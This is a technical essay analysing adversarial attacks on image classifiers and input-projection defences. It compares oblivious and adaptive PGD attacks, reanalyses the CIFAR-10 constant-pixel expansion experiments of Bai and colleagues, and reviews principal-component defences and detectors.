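δₜ₊₁ = Clip(δₜ + α · sign(M∇L(x + Mδₜ, y)))

whereas the oblivious version repeats

δₜ₊₁ = Clip(δₜ + α · sign(∇L(x + δₜ, y)))

The adaptive attacker computes the gradient at the projected point, which is the input the network will process, and uses the mask to set the gradient's constrained entries to zero. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the choice of point matters more than the masking, because moving a constrained pixel has no effect on how far the others can move. Under an ℓ2 budget, both matter. Tramèr and colleagues write PGD for a general norm, with each step taken in the steepest direction the norm allows. For ℓ2, that direction is the gradient divided by its length, so the attacker moves by α · M∇L/‖M∇L‖₂, and the whole step goes into signal coordinates.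 For a subspace, UUᵀ again replaces M.

The derivative of the mask is M at every point, so the attacker can compute the exact gradient without the approximations used against non-differentiable defences. This adds one multiplication by zeros and ones to each step of the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that when a defence puts a smooth preprocessing function in front of a classifier, taking gradients through both is often enough to defeat the defence.

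The attacker may not even need to change the software. Carlini and Wagner studied Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector of adversarial examples, which looked for unusual activity in the last principal components of MNIST images. They traced that activity to the border pixels. The last 74 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images and lie almost entirely on the border, where ordinary attacks leave slightly positive values. They pointed out that an attacker could avoid this by leaving the border unchanged, and showed that attacks restricted to the earlier components get past the detector. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the detector did not distinguish clean from attacked images even without that restriction.

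### An example with an ℓ2 budget

A made-up classifier with one signal coordinate s and one constrained coordinate a, always 0 in training, shows how far apart the results of the two attacks can be. Its score is

s + 10a

and a positive score is the right answer. The clean input is (0.05, 0), which scores 0.05, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.1.

The gradient of the score is (1, 10), so the oblivious attacker moves almost entirely along a, to about (0.04, −0.1). The score drops to about −0.96 and the label flips. The defender then resets a to 0, which raises the score to 0.04 and restores the correct label, so the defence passes this test.

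The adaptive attacker knows that the projection will return a to 0 and so uses the whole budget to change s. The input becomes (−0.05, 0), which scores −0.05 with or without the projection, and the label flips again.

The projection still helps in this example, as the smallest successful budgets show:

| Test | Smallest ℓ2 budget that flips the label |
|---|---|
| No projection | 0.005 |
| Projection, adaptive attack | 0.05 |
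| Projection, oblivious attack | 0.50 |

The projection makes the perturbation an informed attacker needs ten times larger, and the oblivious test overstates that size by another factor of ten. For a linear score, both factors equal √(1 + r²), where r is the ratio of the slope in the constrained direction to the slope in the signal direction. A larger r therefore makes the projection more useful and an oblivious test of it more misleading.

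### Why ℓ∞ attacks do not use up their budget

Bai and colleagues explain the recovery in their experiment in much the same way. They propose that iterative attacks follow the steepest slopes and so use almost all their budget on the inserted pixels rather than the original ones. This explanation suits the ℓ2 example, but their attacks used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which limits each pixel separately, and a sign rule that ignores how steep each slope is. An attack that moves the inserted pixels by 8 grey levels can move all the original pixels just as far.

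With the linear score above and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the oblivious attacker moves both coordinates down by 0.1, to (−0.05, −0.1). The projection restores a but leaves s at −0.05, so the classifier still misclassifies the input.

The same is true of FGSM on any network. The clean image lies on the constraint set, so the oblivious and adaptive attackers compute their first gradient at the same point. The sign function treats each coordinate separately, so masking the gradient before taking its sign gives the same result as masking it afterwards. Under an ℓ∞ budget, an oblivious FGSM attack followed by the reset is therefore identical to an adaptive one, so knowing about the projection gives the attacker no advantage.

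The difference appears from the second step on. By then the oblivious attacker has moved the constrained coordinates, and it computes every later gradient at a point that the network never receives as input once the projection is in place. Some of those gradients may push the signal coordinates the wrong way.

### An example with repeated steps

This can happen when the effect of a signal coordinate depends on the value of a constrained one. A second made-up classifier has the score

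s − 10a − 20as

and again a positive score is right and the clean input is (0.05, 0). The ℓ∞ budget and the step size are both 0.1.

The slope of the score with respect to s is 1 − 20a. On the constraint set, where a is 0, the slope is 1, and the attacker should reduce s. When a exceeds 0.05, the slope becomes negative, and increasing s lowers the score instead. The oblivious attacker's first step moves s down and a up, both by the full budget. The second and third steps, computed at a = 0.1, move s back up:

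| Steps taken | Input (s, a) | Score without projection | Score with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | (−0.05, 0.1) | −0.95 | −0.05 |
| 2 | (0.05, 0.1) | −1.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | (0.15, 0.1) | −1.15 | 0.15 |

The attack gets stronger with every step against the bare classifier. Against the projected classifier, it succeeds after one step, has no effect after two, and after three leaves the score further on the correct side than before the attack. The attacker did not run out of budget, since s has moved by the full 0.1. The adaptive attacker always computes the slope at a = 0, moves s to −0.05 and keeps it there, which gives a score of −0.05.

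Smaller steps don't prevent this. With a step of 0.02, the oblivious attack fools the projected classifier after three steps, returns s to its starting value after six, and reaches s = 0.15 after eleven.

In a real network, the slope for one signal pixel depends on thousands of constrained pixels. Each may influence it only slightly, but an ℓ∞ attacker moves all of them at once, and the influences add up. In a ReLU network, moving the constrained pixels changes the slope by switching neurons on or off. If the total change is large enough to reverse the slopes of many signal pixels, extra steps weaken the attack on the defended network. The measured accuracy then rises, whereas experimenters normally expect extra steps to lower it towards the true robust accuracy.

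The results of Bai and colleagues fit this account. With the reset in place, accuracy was about 60% after BIM with 10 steps and about 88% after PGD with 20. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two attacks may differ in more than the number of steps. But both use the same sign rule and the same budget, so the difference is hard to explain if the attacks only failed because they concentrated their changes on the wrong pixels.

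*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also lists a one-step attack beating an iterative one as a warning sign. The usual explanation there is that the iterative attack is stuck at a local optimum. In the example above, the iterative attack does worse because it targets a different classifier from the one that gives the answer. The score it minimises keeps falling, so it isn't stuck.

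### Evidence from photographs and other networks

Attacks have shown similar losses when computed on one system and used on a slightly different one. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on paper, photographed them with a phone, and fed the photographs to Inception. Their attacks did not account for the camera, so this was an oblivious attack followed by a transformation. Using 102 images for each setting, they counted how many successful adversarial images no longer fooled Inception.

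At a budget of 16 grey levels, photographing undid 12.5% of the successful FGSM attacks and 40.4% of the successful BIM attacks. A second set contained only images that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence. There, photographing undid 5.1% of the FGSM attacks and 60.0% of the BIM attacks. The researchers were surprised that the iterative attack was more fragile in the high-confidence set. They attribute this to iterative attacks relying on subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which the camera disturbs. Blur, noise and JPEG compression also undid many iterative attacks, up to 80–90% in some cases, but none undid all of them.

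Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) measure such combinations in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. They define the interaction between two pixels as the effect of perturbing both, minus the effects of perturbing each one alone. They prove that, on average, multi-step attacks produce interactions at least as large as those of a single step of roughly the same total size. The proof covers attacks that follow the raw gradient instead of its sign, but the second example shows the same pattern. After one step, the two changes lower the score by 1.0 together but would lower it by 0.1 and 1.1 separately, so the interaction is −0.2. After three steps, they lower it by 1.2 together. Separately, the change in a would lower it by 1.1 and the change in s would raise it by 0.1, so the interaction is +0.2. The final change in s helps the attacker only in combination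 with the change in a, and the projection removes the change in a.

Wang and colleagues also attacked two families of ImageNet networks and tested the perturbations made against each family on the other. Perturbations with larger interactions transferred less well, and penalising interactions during the attack improved transfer.

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, argue that repeated gradient steps carry an attack away from the data manifold, into regions where different networks disagree and where the attack exploits quirks of the one it was computed on. They therefore pass the image through a projection P at every step and compute the loss on the result. This objective, L(P(x + δ), y), has the same form as the adaptive attack on a projection defence, although their attack is meant to transfer to other networks. P can be a simple operation,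 such as resizing the image or reducing its number of grey levels, or a diffusion model that regenerates the image. The method improved the transfer of ten existing attacks, but it also learns a good starting perturbation, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of the projection alone.

The loss of effect is not inevitable, however. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, computed attacks on one ImageNet network, ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on several others. At a fixed step size, the iterative attack transferred better with more steps until it reached a plateau, and with enough steps it transferred better than FGSM. They argue that earlier iterative attacks transferred badly partly because they stopped too soon. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign ends up well inside its budget, so a short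 iterative attack makes a smaller total change than FGSM. This may partly explain Kurakin and colleagues' result, since their rule gives only 20 steps of one grey level at a budget of 16.

Zhang and colleagues' finding doesn't carry over directly to projection. In their experiments, the second network received the whole perturbation, so any combination of pixel changes that worked on both networks stayed intact. When a combination involves both constrained and signal pixels, a projection always removes the changes to one of the two groups. If the network relies little on such combinations, extra steps don't weaken an oblivious attack, which may come close to the adaptive one. If it relies on them heavily, its accuracy can be high under an oblivious attack even though the adaptive attack fools it easily.

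## Resetting inserted constant pixels: the CIFAR-10 experiment and where it fails

Bai and colleagues published their experiment with inserted constant pixels in February 2026. In the main setting, iterative attacks reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 95.63% to 0.00%. Resetting the inserted pixels restored it to 88.11% for one attack and 60.02% for another. In other settings the reset restored almost no accuracy, and those failures are the best guide to interpreting the high figures.

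### The expanded images

The method, which Bai and colleagues call symmetry-breaking dimensional expansion, spreads the pixels of an image over a larger grid and fills the gaps with a constant. The spacing F is the distance between neighbouring original pixels, so F = 1 gives the ordinary image. The main experiment uses F = 5 and a constant of 0, so a 32 by 32 image becomes 160 by 160, with 1,024 original pixels (the signal coordinates) and 24,576 inserted ones (the constrained coordinates).

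The classifier is ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. Its first layer moves a 7×7 kernel across the image in steps of s pixels, where s, the stride, is 2 in the main experiment.

Bai and colleagues used oblivious attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 in the expanded image.

| Attack | Accuracy without the reset | Accuracy with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.63% | 95.63% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 88.11% |
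| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 86.25% |
| BIM | 0.00% | 60.02% |
| APGD | 0.00% | 88.10% |
| APGD-T | 0.00% | 86.86% |

ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images reached a clean accuracy of 90.47%, so the expansion appeared to add about five points.

The paper gives two averages for the five accuracies under attack in the last column, 81.87% in one table, which is correct, and 85.88% in another. The second table compares fill values, and all six of its averages after the reset are between 4 and 5 points higher than the true averages of the figures beside them.

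The choice of constant made little difference. Bai and colleagues tried 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and two periodic fill patterns. Clean accuracy stayed between 95.34% and 95.65%. Without the reset, every attack reduced accuracy to 0.00%. With the reset, accuracy was 86% to 88% after PGD, 81% to 86% after AutoAttack and 55% to 60% after BIM.

Bai and colleagues conclude that the network is fragile to changes in the inserted pixels and stable to changes in the original ones. They argue that because the inserted pixels never change during training, the loss becomes very steep in those directions. Iterative attacks follow these steep directions, so resetting the pixels removes nearly all of the attack's effect. They also see this as a geometric explanation for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since the network becomes more accurate by making the loss steep in directions that lead away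 from the data, and attackers exploit that steepness.

### Signs of a weak attack

The paper reports no adaptive attack, so the figures in the last column are only upper bounds on the defended network's robust accuracy. The lowest, 60.02%, is the tightest bound. BIM found an allowed perturbation that defeats the reset on about 40% of images, so the table cannot be read as showing that the network withstands attack on more than 80% of them.

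Bunzel reports that the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench average 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. A network with ordinary training and a one-line reset would be 11 points ahead of the best of these models if judged only by its 86.25% after AutoAttack, but it is 15 points behind on the BIM result.

The ranking of the attacks is also odd. BIM, the oldest and simplest of the five, did by far the most damage. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists similar reversals as warning signs, where one-step attacks beat iterative ones or an attacker without access to gradients beats one who has it.

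AutoAttack also did worse than APGD-T, one of the four attacks it combines. With a spacing of 3 and a stride of 2, accuracy after the reset was 83.37% under AutoAttack and 72.50% under APGD-T. The same kind of reversal appears in nearly half of the settings that Bai and colleagues tested. The standard version of AutoAttack runs its attacks in turn and gives each one only the images that have not yet fooled the network. Without the reset, the first attack fools the network on almost every image, which leaves very few for the other three. The images that the defender resets therefore come mostly from the first attack, which stopped as soon as it fooled the network without the reset.

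BIM probably benefited from its starting point as well as from taking fewer steps than PGD. It starts from the clean image, so its first gradient is correct for the defended network. PGD usually starts from a random perturbation of the image, which shifts all 24,576 inserted pixels, so it computes even its first gradient at the wrong point.

The advantage of fewer steps fits an earlier finding in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) that multi-step attacks transfer between networks somewhat less well than single-step ones.

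### Twenty-four combinations of spacing and stride

Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with spacings from 2 to 9 and strides of 2, 3 and 4. The next table gives the accuracy after the reset, averaged over the five attacks.

| Spacing F | Stride 2 | Stride 3 | Stride 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 77.2% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 73.5% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 83.2% | 87.1% |
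| 6 | 59.2% | 31.2% | 73.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| 8 | 17.9% | 81.3% | 34.1% |
| 9 | 69.1% | 58.3% | 86.5% |

The averages differ greatly, while clean accuracy stays between 93.3% and 95.8%. The paper reports that the reset works less well when F is a multiple of the stride. It attributes this to the kernel repeatedly landing on the same phase of the grid, which makes the network learn less well that the inserted pixels are constant. An attack then uses more of its budget on the original pixels, and the reset cancels less of it.

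That account does not fully explain the four settings with near-zero accuracy, where no attack left more than 0.20% after the reset. The reset removed every change to the inserted pixels, so the changes to the original pixels must have been enough on their own to make the network misclassify the images. In all four settings, F divides s. The paper lists one of them, a spacing of 2 with a stride of 4, as a case where F is a multiple of the stride, but it is not.

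### Which weights touch an original pixel

A short calculation shows why this matters. It is an inference from the published tables and differs from the authors' explanation.

Take one row of the image, with original pixels at positions 0, F, 2F and so on. The centre of the kernel stops at positions 0, s, 2s and so on, provided that the layer pads the image with three extra pixels at each edge, as is usual for a kernel of this width. The seven weights in a row of the kernel then sit at offsets −3 to 3 from the centre. At the nth stop, the weight at offset j multiplies the pixel at position

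ns + j

and this is an original pixel only if ns + j is a multiple of F. As the kernel moves, the remainder of ns after division by F runs through the multiples of g, where g is the greatest common divisor of F and s. The weight at offset j therefore meets an original pixel somewhere in the image if j is divisible by g, and never does otherwise.

With F = 5 and s = 2, g is 1, and each of the kernel's 49 weights falls on original pixels at some positions of the kernel. With F = s = 2, g is 2, and only the 3 × 3 = 9 weights at offsets −2, 0 and 2 along each axis ever fall on original pixels. F = s = 3 also leaves 9 weights, at offsets −3, 0 and 3, and F = s = 4 leaves only the central weight.

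When F divides s, these few weights land on an original pixel at every filter position. Only the other weights multiply inserted pixels, and they get no gradient when the constant is 0. If the constant is nonzero, each of them adds the same amount at every position away from the edges, and the normalisation step after the first layer of a ResNet subtracts that amount.

Weight decay (L2 regularisation) then shrinks the idle weights. Earlier work on input expansion used a learning rate that fell gradually from 0.1 to zero, a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Over 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, those settings would shrink an idle weight to less than a hundred-millionth of its initial size. If Bai and colleagues trained similarly, the inserted pixels had practically no effect on the network's output by the end of training.

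An attacker can then affect the network only through the original pixels, and resetting the inserted ones changes nothing the network responds to. The oblivious attack is therefore in effect an adaptive one. This happens in only these four of the paper's settings, and in them the defended network has almost no robust accuracy.

The attacks also rank in their usual order in these four settings, with BIM leaving the most accuracy (0.08%, 0.07%, 0.20% and 0.02%) and the stronger attacks leaving less. In the other 20 settings, BIM leaves the least. This warning sign appears in exactly the settings where the inserted pixels can influence the network.

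### More influential pixels, higher accuracy after the reset

The same calculation applies to the other settings. The original pixels and the inserted pixels that touch trained weights together occupy every position whose row and column are both multiples of g, so there are (F/g)² − 1 such inserted pixels for each original pixel. The following table groups all 24 settings by this number.

| Influential inserted pixels per original pixel | Settings (F, s) | Average accuracy after the reset |
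|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2), (3, 3), (2, 4), (4, 4) | 0.0% in all four |
| 3 | (4, 2), (6, 3), (8, 4), (2, 3) | 26.9%, 31.2%, 34.1%, 54.7% |
| 8 | (9, 3), (6, 2), (6, 4), (3, 2), (3, 4) | 58.3%, 59.2%, 73.5%, 76.1%, 77.2% |
| 15 | (8, 2), (4, 3) | 17.9%, 73.5% |
| 24 or more | (9, 2), (7, 2), (8, 3), (5, 2), (5, 3), (7, 3), (9, 4), (5, 4), (7, 4) | 69.1% to 87.9% |

Accuracy after the reset mostly rises with the number of inserted pixels that an attacker can exploit, though the setting (8, 2) is a clear exception. The number of pixels also doesn't explain why, within a row of the table, accuracy is lowest in the settings where F is a multiple of the stride. That pattern, which the authors noticed, has some further cause.

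This pattern makes more sense if the inserted pixels act as decoys than if the figures measure real robustness. Real robustness would mean that adding more ways to attack the bare network made the defended network more stable along its original pixels, which would be strange. In the main setting, a 7×7 window contains on average about two original pixels and 47 inserted ones. The kernel learned its weights from images in which only the original pixels could differ from zero, but an attacker can change all 49. The first layer's outputs can then change far more than they could if only the original pixels changed, so the attacker's gradients are a poor guide to the defended network.

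The steep slopes could then be a side effect of weight sharing rather than something the network learned about the inserted pixels. The kernel has to respond strongly to a few scattered pixels, and it responds just as strongly when an attacker changes the inserted pixels between them.

These results don't prove that the network in the main setting has a robust accuracy near zero. Its weights differ from those of the four networks that failed completely, so it could in principle be more stable along the original pixels. But all of them had ordinary training on the same pictures, and the only evidence for such stability comes from an attack aimed at a different classifier. Running PGD on the main network with the inserted pixels held at zero would show whether it is more stable.

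### Where the extra accuracy comes from

The other half of the argument is that the inserted pixels cause the rise in clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%. This claim goes back to *Symmetry Breaking in Neural Network Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which doubled the width and height of images and filled the new positions with 0.5. ResNet-18 reached about 94% on CIFAR-10, and all five architectures tested learned faster on the expanded images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. Tests with spacings up to 5 and fill values from 0 to 1 also showed gains.

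Swapping two hidden neurons of a network, along with their weights, leaves its output unchanged, so the loss has many equivalent minima. Zhang and colleagues argue that a constant input breaks this symmetry, as an external magnetic field breaks the symmetry between up and down spins, and that training then gets stuck less often.

The argument has a gap because if two neurons are swapped along with their weights from the constant input, the output is unchanged and the symmetry remains. The constant input only acts as a bias, which most networks already have. Filling the new positions with random numbers also improved accuracy in the paper's tests, so the gain does not seem to depend on using a constant.

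The larger image size may explain the gain more simply. Zhang and colleagues used the standard ResNet-18 from the Torchvision software library, which is designed for ImageNet photographs about 224 pixels wide. Its first convolution and the pooling layer after it each have a stride of 2, so a CIFAR-10 image shrinks from 32 by 32 to 8 by 8 before it reaches the main body of the network, losing much of its fine detail. Their method kept the number of weights the same for expanded and raw images, which rules out a larger network as the cause of the gain, but finer sampling of the expanded images could still be the cause.

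In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of image size without inserting any constants. They trained the ImageNet version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images at their original size and again after using interpolation, which adds no information, to enlarge them to 224 by 224. Accuracy rose from 84.64% to 92.79%. At 1,024 by 1,024 it fell to 86.77%, so the network works best at an intermediate size. They trained for only 30 passes, which probably explains why their figures are lower than those of Bai and colleagues.

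Changing the network instead of the image had almost the same effect. Richter and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 that has a smaller kernel and stride in the first layer and no pooling layer after it. It reached 91.95% accuracy on the images at their original size. The corresponding change to the deeper ResNet-34 raised accuracy from 82.76% to 92.21%.

Richter and colleagues also placed the original 32 by 32 images at random positions on a black canvas of 160 by 160 pixels. Bai and colleagues used the same canvas size and number of black pixels, but here the original pixels stay next to each other. The layers of the network behaved much as they did on the small images, with the later ones contributing little to the answer. Enlarging the picture itself to 160 by 160 greatly changed how much each layer contributed. The layers' contributions therefore seem to depend on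 the size of the object rather than the number of black pixels. The random positions make this an imperfect test of the symmetry argument, because no pixel was black in every example.

Other work confirms how much the early strides matter. *Learning strides in convolutional neural networks* (2022) tried six random sets of strides in ResNet-18, and accuracy ranged from 48.2% to 66.8% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) reduced the stride of ResNet-18's first convolution from 2 to 1, which raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, from 50.45% to 58.93%.

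### A control hidden in the tables

Bai and colleagues did not compare their expanded images with images enlarged in some other way, but one of their 24 settings is close to such a control. With F = s = 2, the kernel's nine working weights always cover a 3×3 block of neighbouring original pixels, and each step moves the block by one original pixel. For clean images, this is equivalent to a 3×3 kernel with a stride of 1 and one pixel of padding. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) describes this same configuration as the first layer of the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18.

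The inserted pixels contribute nothing in this setting, and clean accuracy was 95.13%, which accounts for about nine tenths of the gain from 90.47% to 95.63%. Setting F = s = 3 produces the same effective first layer in a different way, and accuracy was 95.10%, as close as two training runs of the same network could be expected to come. Zhang and colleagues used a spacing of 2 with the standard stride of 2 in their main experiments, so the same explanation applies to their ResNet-18 result.

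Across the 24 settings, clean accuracy increases with the size of the first layer's output grid, which is roughly 32F/s positions wide.

| Width of the first layer's output | Number of settings | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 93.33% |
| 22 to 24 | 2 | 93.70% to 94.18% |
| 32 | 3 | 95.10% to 95.39% |
| 40 to 56 | 6 | 95.00% to 95.70% |
| 64 | 3 | 95.74% to 95.83% |
| 72 to 96 | 6 | 95.14% to 95.63% |
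| 112 to 144 | 3 | 94.52% to 95.19% |

The three most accurate networks all have an output 64 positions wide, although their spacings are 4, 6 and 8. Accuracy falls at smaller and larger widths, as it did when Richter and colleagues made their images too small or too large. The small differences near the top may be partly chance. Width is not the only factor, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 image at a stride of 2 also gives an output 16 positions wide, yet the unexpanded network reached only 90.47%. A kernel that covers 7×7 original pixels may be too coarse for such small pictures.

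Ordinary networks reach similar accuracy without inserted pixels. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) reports a test error of 4.72% (95.28% accuracy) for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual random shifts and flips of the training images. Bunzel uses a lower baseline of 93.02% for the same architecture. Accuracy depends on the training recipe, but 95.63% is normal for a ResNet-18 that suits its images, and 90.47% is low.

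### Constants in networks without a stride

Strides cannot explain every gain from input expansion, because some of the networks that benefited are not convolutional. Zhang and colleagues found improvements on about three quarters of 20 differential equations, and accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative rose from 83.40% to 83.67%. They say the method helps most when the original network is poor and can make a good one slightly worse.

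In *Hardware-Friendly Input Expansion for Accelerating Function Approximation*, Lou, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of the idea. They trained small fully connected networks to reproduce ten functions of one variable, and surrounded that variable with constant inputs. Adding four copies of π reduced the average squared error from 0.076 to 0.026. A control network with no added inputs, but with slightly wider layers to give it about as many weights, reached 0.050. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra weights, but the errors varied so much between functions that the comparison is weak.

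Lou and colleagues compared different constants and found that zeros did worst, with an error 1.47 times that of π. They conclude that zeros fail to break the symmetry. If so, the symmetry argument cannot explain the main result of Bai and colleagues, who inserted zeros and still got the full gain. Subtracting the average pixel value before the first layer, as software often does, would not resolve this conflict. It would make the inserted zeros nonzero, but it would also bring a fill of 0.5 close to zero, since the CIFAR-10 average is a little under 0.5, and that fill gave the full gain as well.

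The result for zeros also shows how noisy the test is. A fully connected network with extra inputs that are always zero can compute the same functions as one without them. If the ranking of constants uses the error of 0.026 as its reference, the zero-filled networks had an error of about 0.038, half that of the unexpanded networks. Nearly all of the difference between these two groups must come from the random initial weights, and it is larger than the difference between zeros and π.

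The tables of Bai and colleagues show that an image classifier can gain accuracy without the weakness they believe comes with it. With F = s = 4, the network reached 95.39% accuracy on clean images even though no inserted pixel influenced it. A designer can get that accuracy by changing the first layer and leaving the images as they are, so that there are no inserted pixels to reset.

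## Projecting onto principal components: accuracy cost and attacks inside the subspace

Ordinary images rarely satisfy an exact constraint, unlike images with inserted constant pixels, so the defender has to estimate a subspace that holds most of the data, usually from the leading principal components. Projecting onto this subspace discards part of every clean image.

### How much the projection discards

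The next table shows how many leading components hold a given share of the variance. The 90% and 95% figures come from Melamed and colleagues, and the 99% figure for MNIST comes from *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017).

| Share of variance kept | MNIST (784 dimensions) | CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86 | 98 |
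| 95% | 153 | 216 |
| 99% | 331 | about 620 |

A defender who keeps 95% of the variance on CIFAR-10 removes 2,856 of the 3,072 directions an attacker could use. But discarding the other 5% changes a typical pixel value by about 14 grey levels, because CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range. Discarding only 1% changes it by about 6, and the usual attack budget is 8. A network trained on ordinary images may misclassify images changed this much, so the defenders in the main experiments trained new networks on projected images. Unlike a simple reset, the defence then changes the network's weights.

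Variance is also a poor guide to what a classifier needs. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a problem in which nearly all the useful information is in a coordinate with almost no variance. For a training set of 50,000 examples, each input has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns one of two classes to each of their 4.2 million combinations. The last coordinate is tiny, for example 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other.

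A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right. That coordinate holds 0.05% of the variance, so a defender who keeps 99.9% of the variance discards it. The classifier must then learn the arbitrary rule from training data that cover at most 1.2% of the combinations, and it can only guess on the rest. Its accuracy falls from 100% to about 51%, even when there is no attack. Without the projection, an attacker who can change the input by 0.1 could cause the same loss by setting the last coordinate to zero.

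Real images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found that a network can still classify unattacked CIFAR-10 images well using some subspaces that hold only a tiny part of the variance, so low-variance components contain more than noise.

### Training on the leading components

Bhagoji and colleagues were among the first to use principal components as a defence. They compute the components from the training data, keep the first k, and train a new classifier on the projected data. They then apply the same projection to every input at test time.

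They explain the benefit with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each class. If a component varies little, the classifier needs a large weight to make use of it. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 1 and another 0.1. To influence the score equally, they need weights in the ratio 1 to 10. If each component adds 1 to an input's score, the total is 2, but an ℓ2 change of 0.2, mostly along the second component, brings it to zero. A classifier that uses only the first component gives the same input a score of 1, half as much, but the attacker needs a change of 1 to bring that to zero, which is five times as large.

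Bhagoji and colleagues tested the method on linear SVMs and small fully connected networks, using MNIST and a set of smartphone motion recordings. Each recording has 561 features, and the classifier must identify which of six activities, such as walking or sitting, the person was doing.

Their white-box attacker knew the projection and all the classifier's parameters. For the neural networks, they added the projection as a first linear layer and computed the attack's gradients through it, so the attack was adaptive. They attacked the SVMs with an exact method and the networks with FGSM, an ℓ2 version of FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

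| Classifier | Components kept | Adaptive attack | Attack success without projection | Attack success with projection | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, MNIST | 80 of 784 | Exact, ℓ2 size 0.5 | 99.0% | 19.8% | 0.9 points |
| Network, MNIST | 40 of 784 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 size 1.0 | about 65% | 29.5% | 0.8 points |
| Network, MNIST | 40 of 784 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 size 1.5 | about 90% | 63.8% | 0.8 points |
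| Network, MNIST | 40 of 784 | FGSM, ℓ∞ size 0.11 | 91.6% | 48.9% | 0.8 points |
| SVM, motion data | 70 of 561 | Exact, ℓ2 size 0.5 | 77.3% | 48.3% | 2.3 points |

Bhagoji and colleagues summarise the results as a twofold reduction in attack success for a 0.5% to 2% loss of clean accuracy. This is a gain against an informed attacker, but a larger perturbation cancels it. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the undefended network on 90% of images with a perturbation of length 1.5, and needed a length of 2.16 to fool the defended network as often.

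The loss in accuracy depends on the data. On MNIST, the network kept almost all its accuracy down to 60 components (97.38%, against 97.47% without the defence). On the motion data, the SVM's accuracy fell from 96.67% to 94.60% at 90 components and to 91.11% at 30. The experiments did not include CIFAR-10, where the discarded components may matter more.

The same experiments include an oblivious attack, computed on the original SVM and then applied to the defended one. With perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.5 and 80 components kept, it succeeded on 2% of images, while the adaptive attack succeeded on almost 20%. Testing only the oblivious attack would have understated the attacker's success by a factor of about ten. Keeping more of the variance weakened the defence even against the oblivious attack. At an ℓ2 size of 1.0, that attack succeeded on 5.9% of images when the defender kept 100 components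 and on 56.7% with 331, which hold 99% of the variance.

Shrinking the low-variance components worked slightly better than discarding them. This method multiplies each component by a power of its variance, with an adjustable exponent. At a middle setting, the ℓ2 version of FGSM at size 1.5 succeeded on 34.4% of images, compared with 39.2% for the 40-component projection and 72.4% for the undefended network. Clean accuracy was 97.32%, 0.15 points below that of the undefended network. Making the low-variance components harder for the classifier to use therefore has much the same effect as blocking them completely.

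### The detector and the border pixels

A defender can also keep the late components and use them to detect an attack. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) divided each component of an image by its standard deviation in the training data to put all the components on the same scale. They then measured the spread of the last components' values, starting from the 700th component on MNIST and the 2,500th on CIFAR-10. Adversarial images usually had a much larger spread than clean ones.

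The detector's score is how often a random adversarial image has a larger spread than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. For FGSM, the score was 100% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For an iterative attack, it was 100% on MNIST and 92.8% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, every FGSM image was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average clean image.

Such extreme numbers come from the black border pixels, which Carlini and Wagner identified as the reason for the detector's success on MNIST. Each MNIST digit sits in the middle of a larger grid, so the last 74 components, which lie on the border, hardly vary. The detector therefore divides by numbers that are practically zero, and an attack that brightens a border pixel even slightly produces an enormous value.

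In MNIST, the constraint is nearly exact only at the border, so a defender can reset the border pixels with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit is also small if the network is equally sensitive in all directions, because removing 74 of 784 directions would then increase the ℓ2 perturbation an attacker needs by only 5%.

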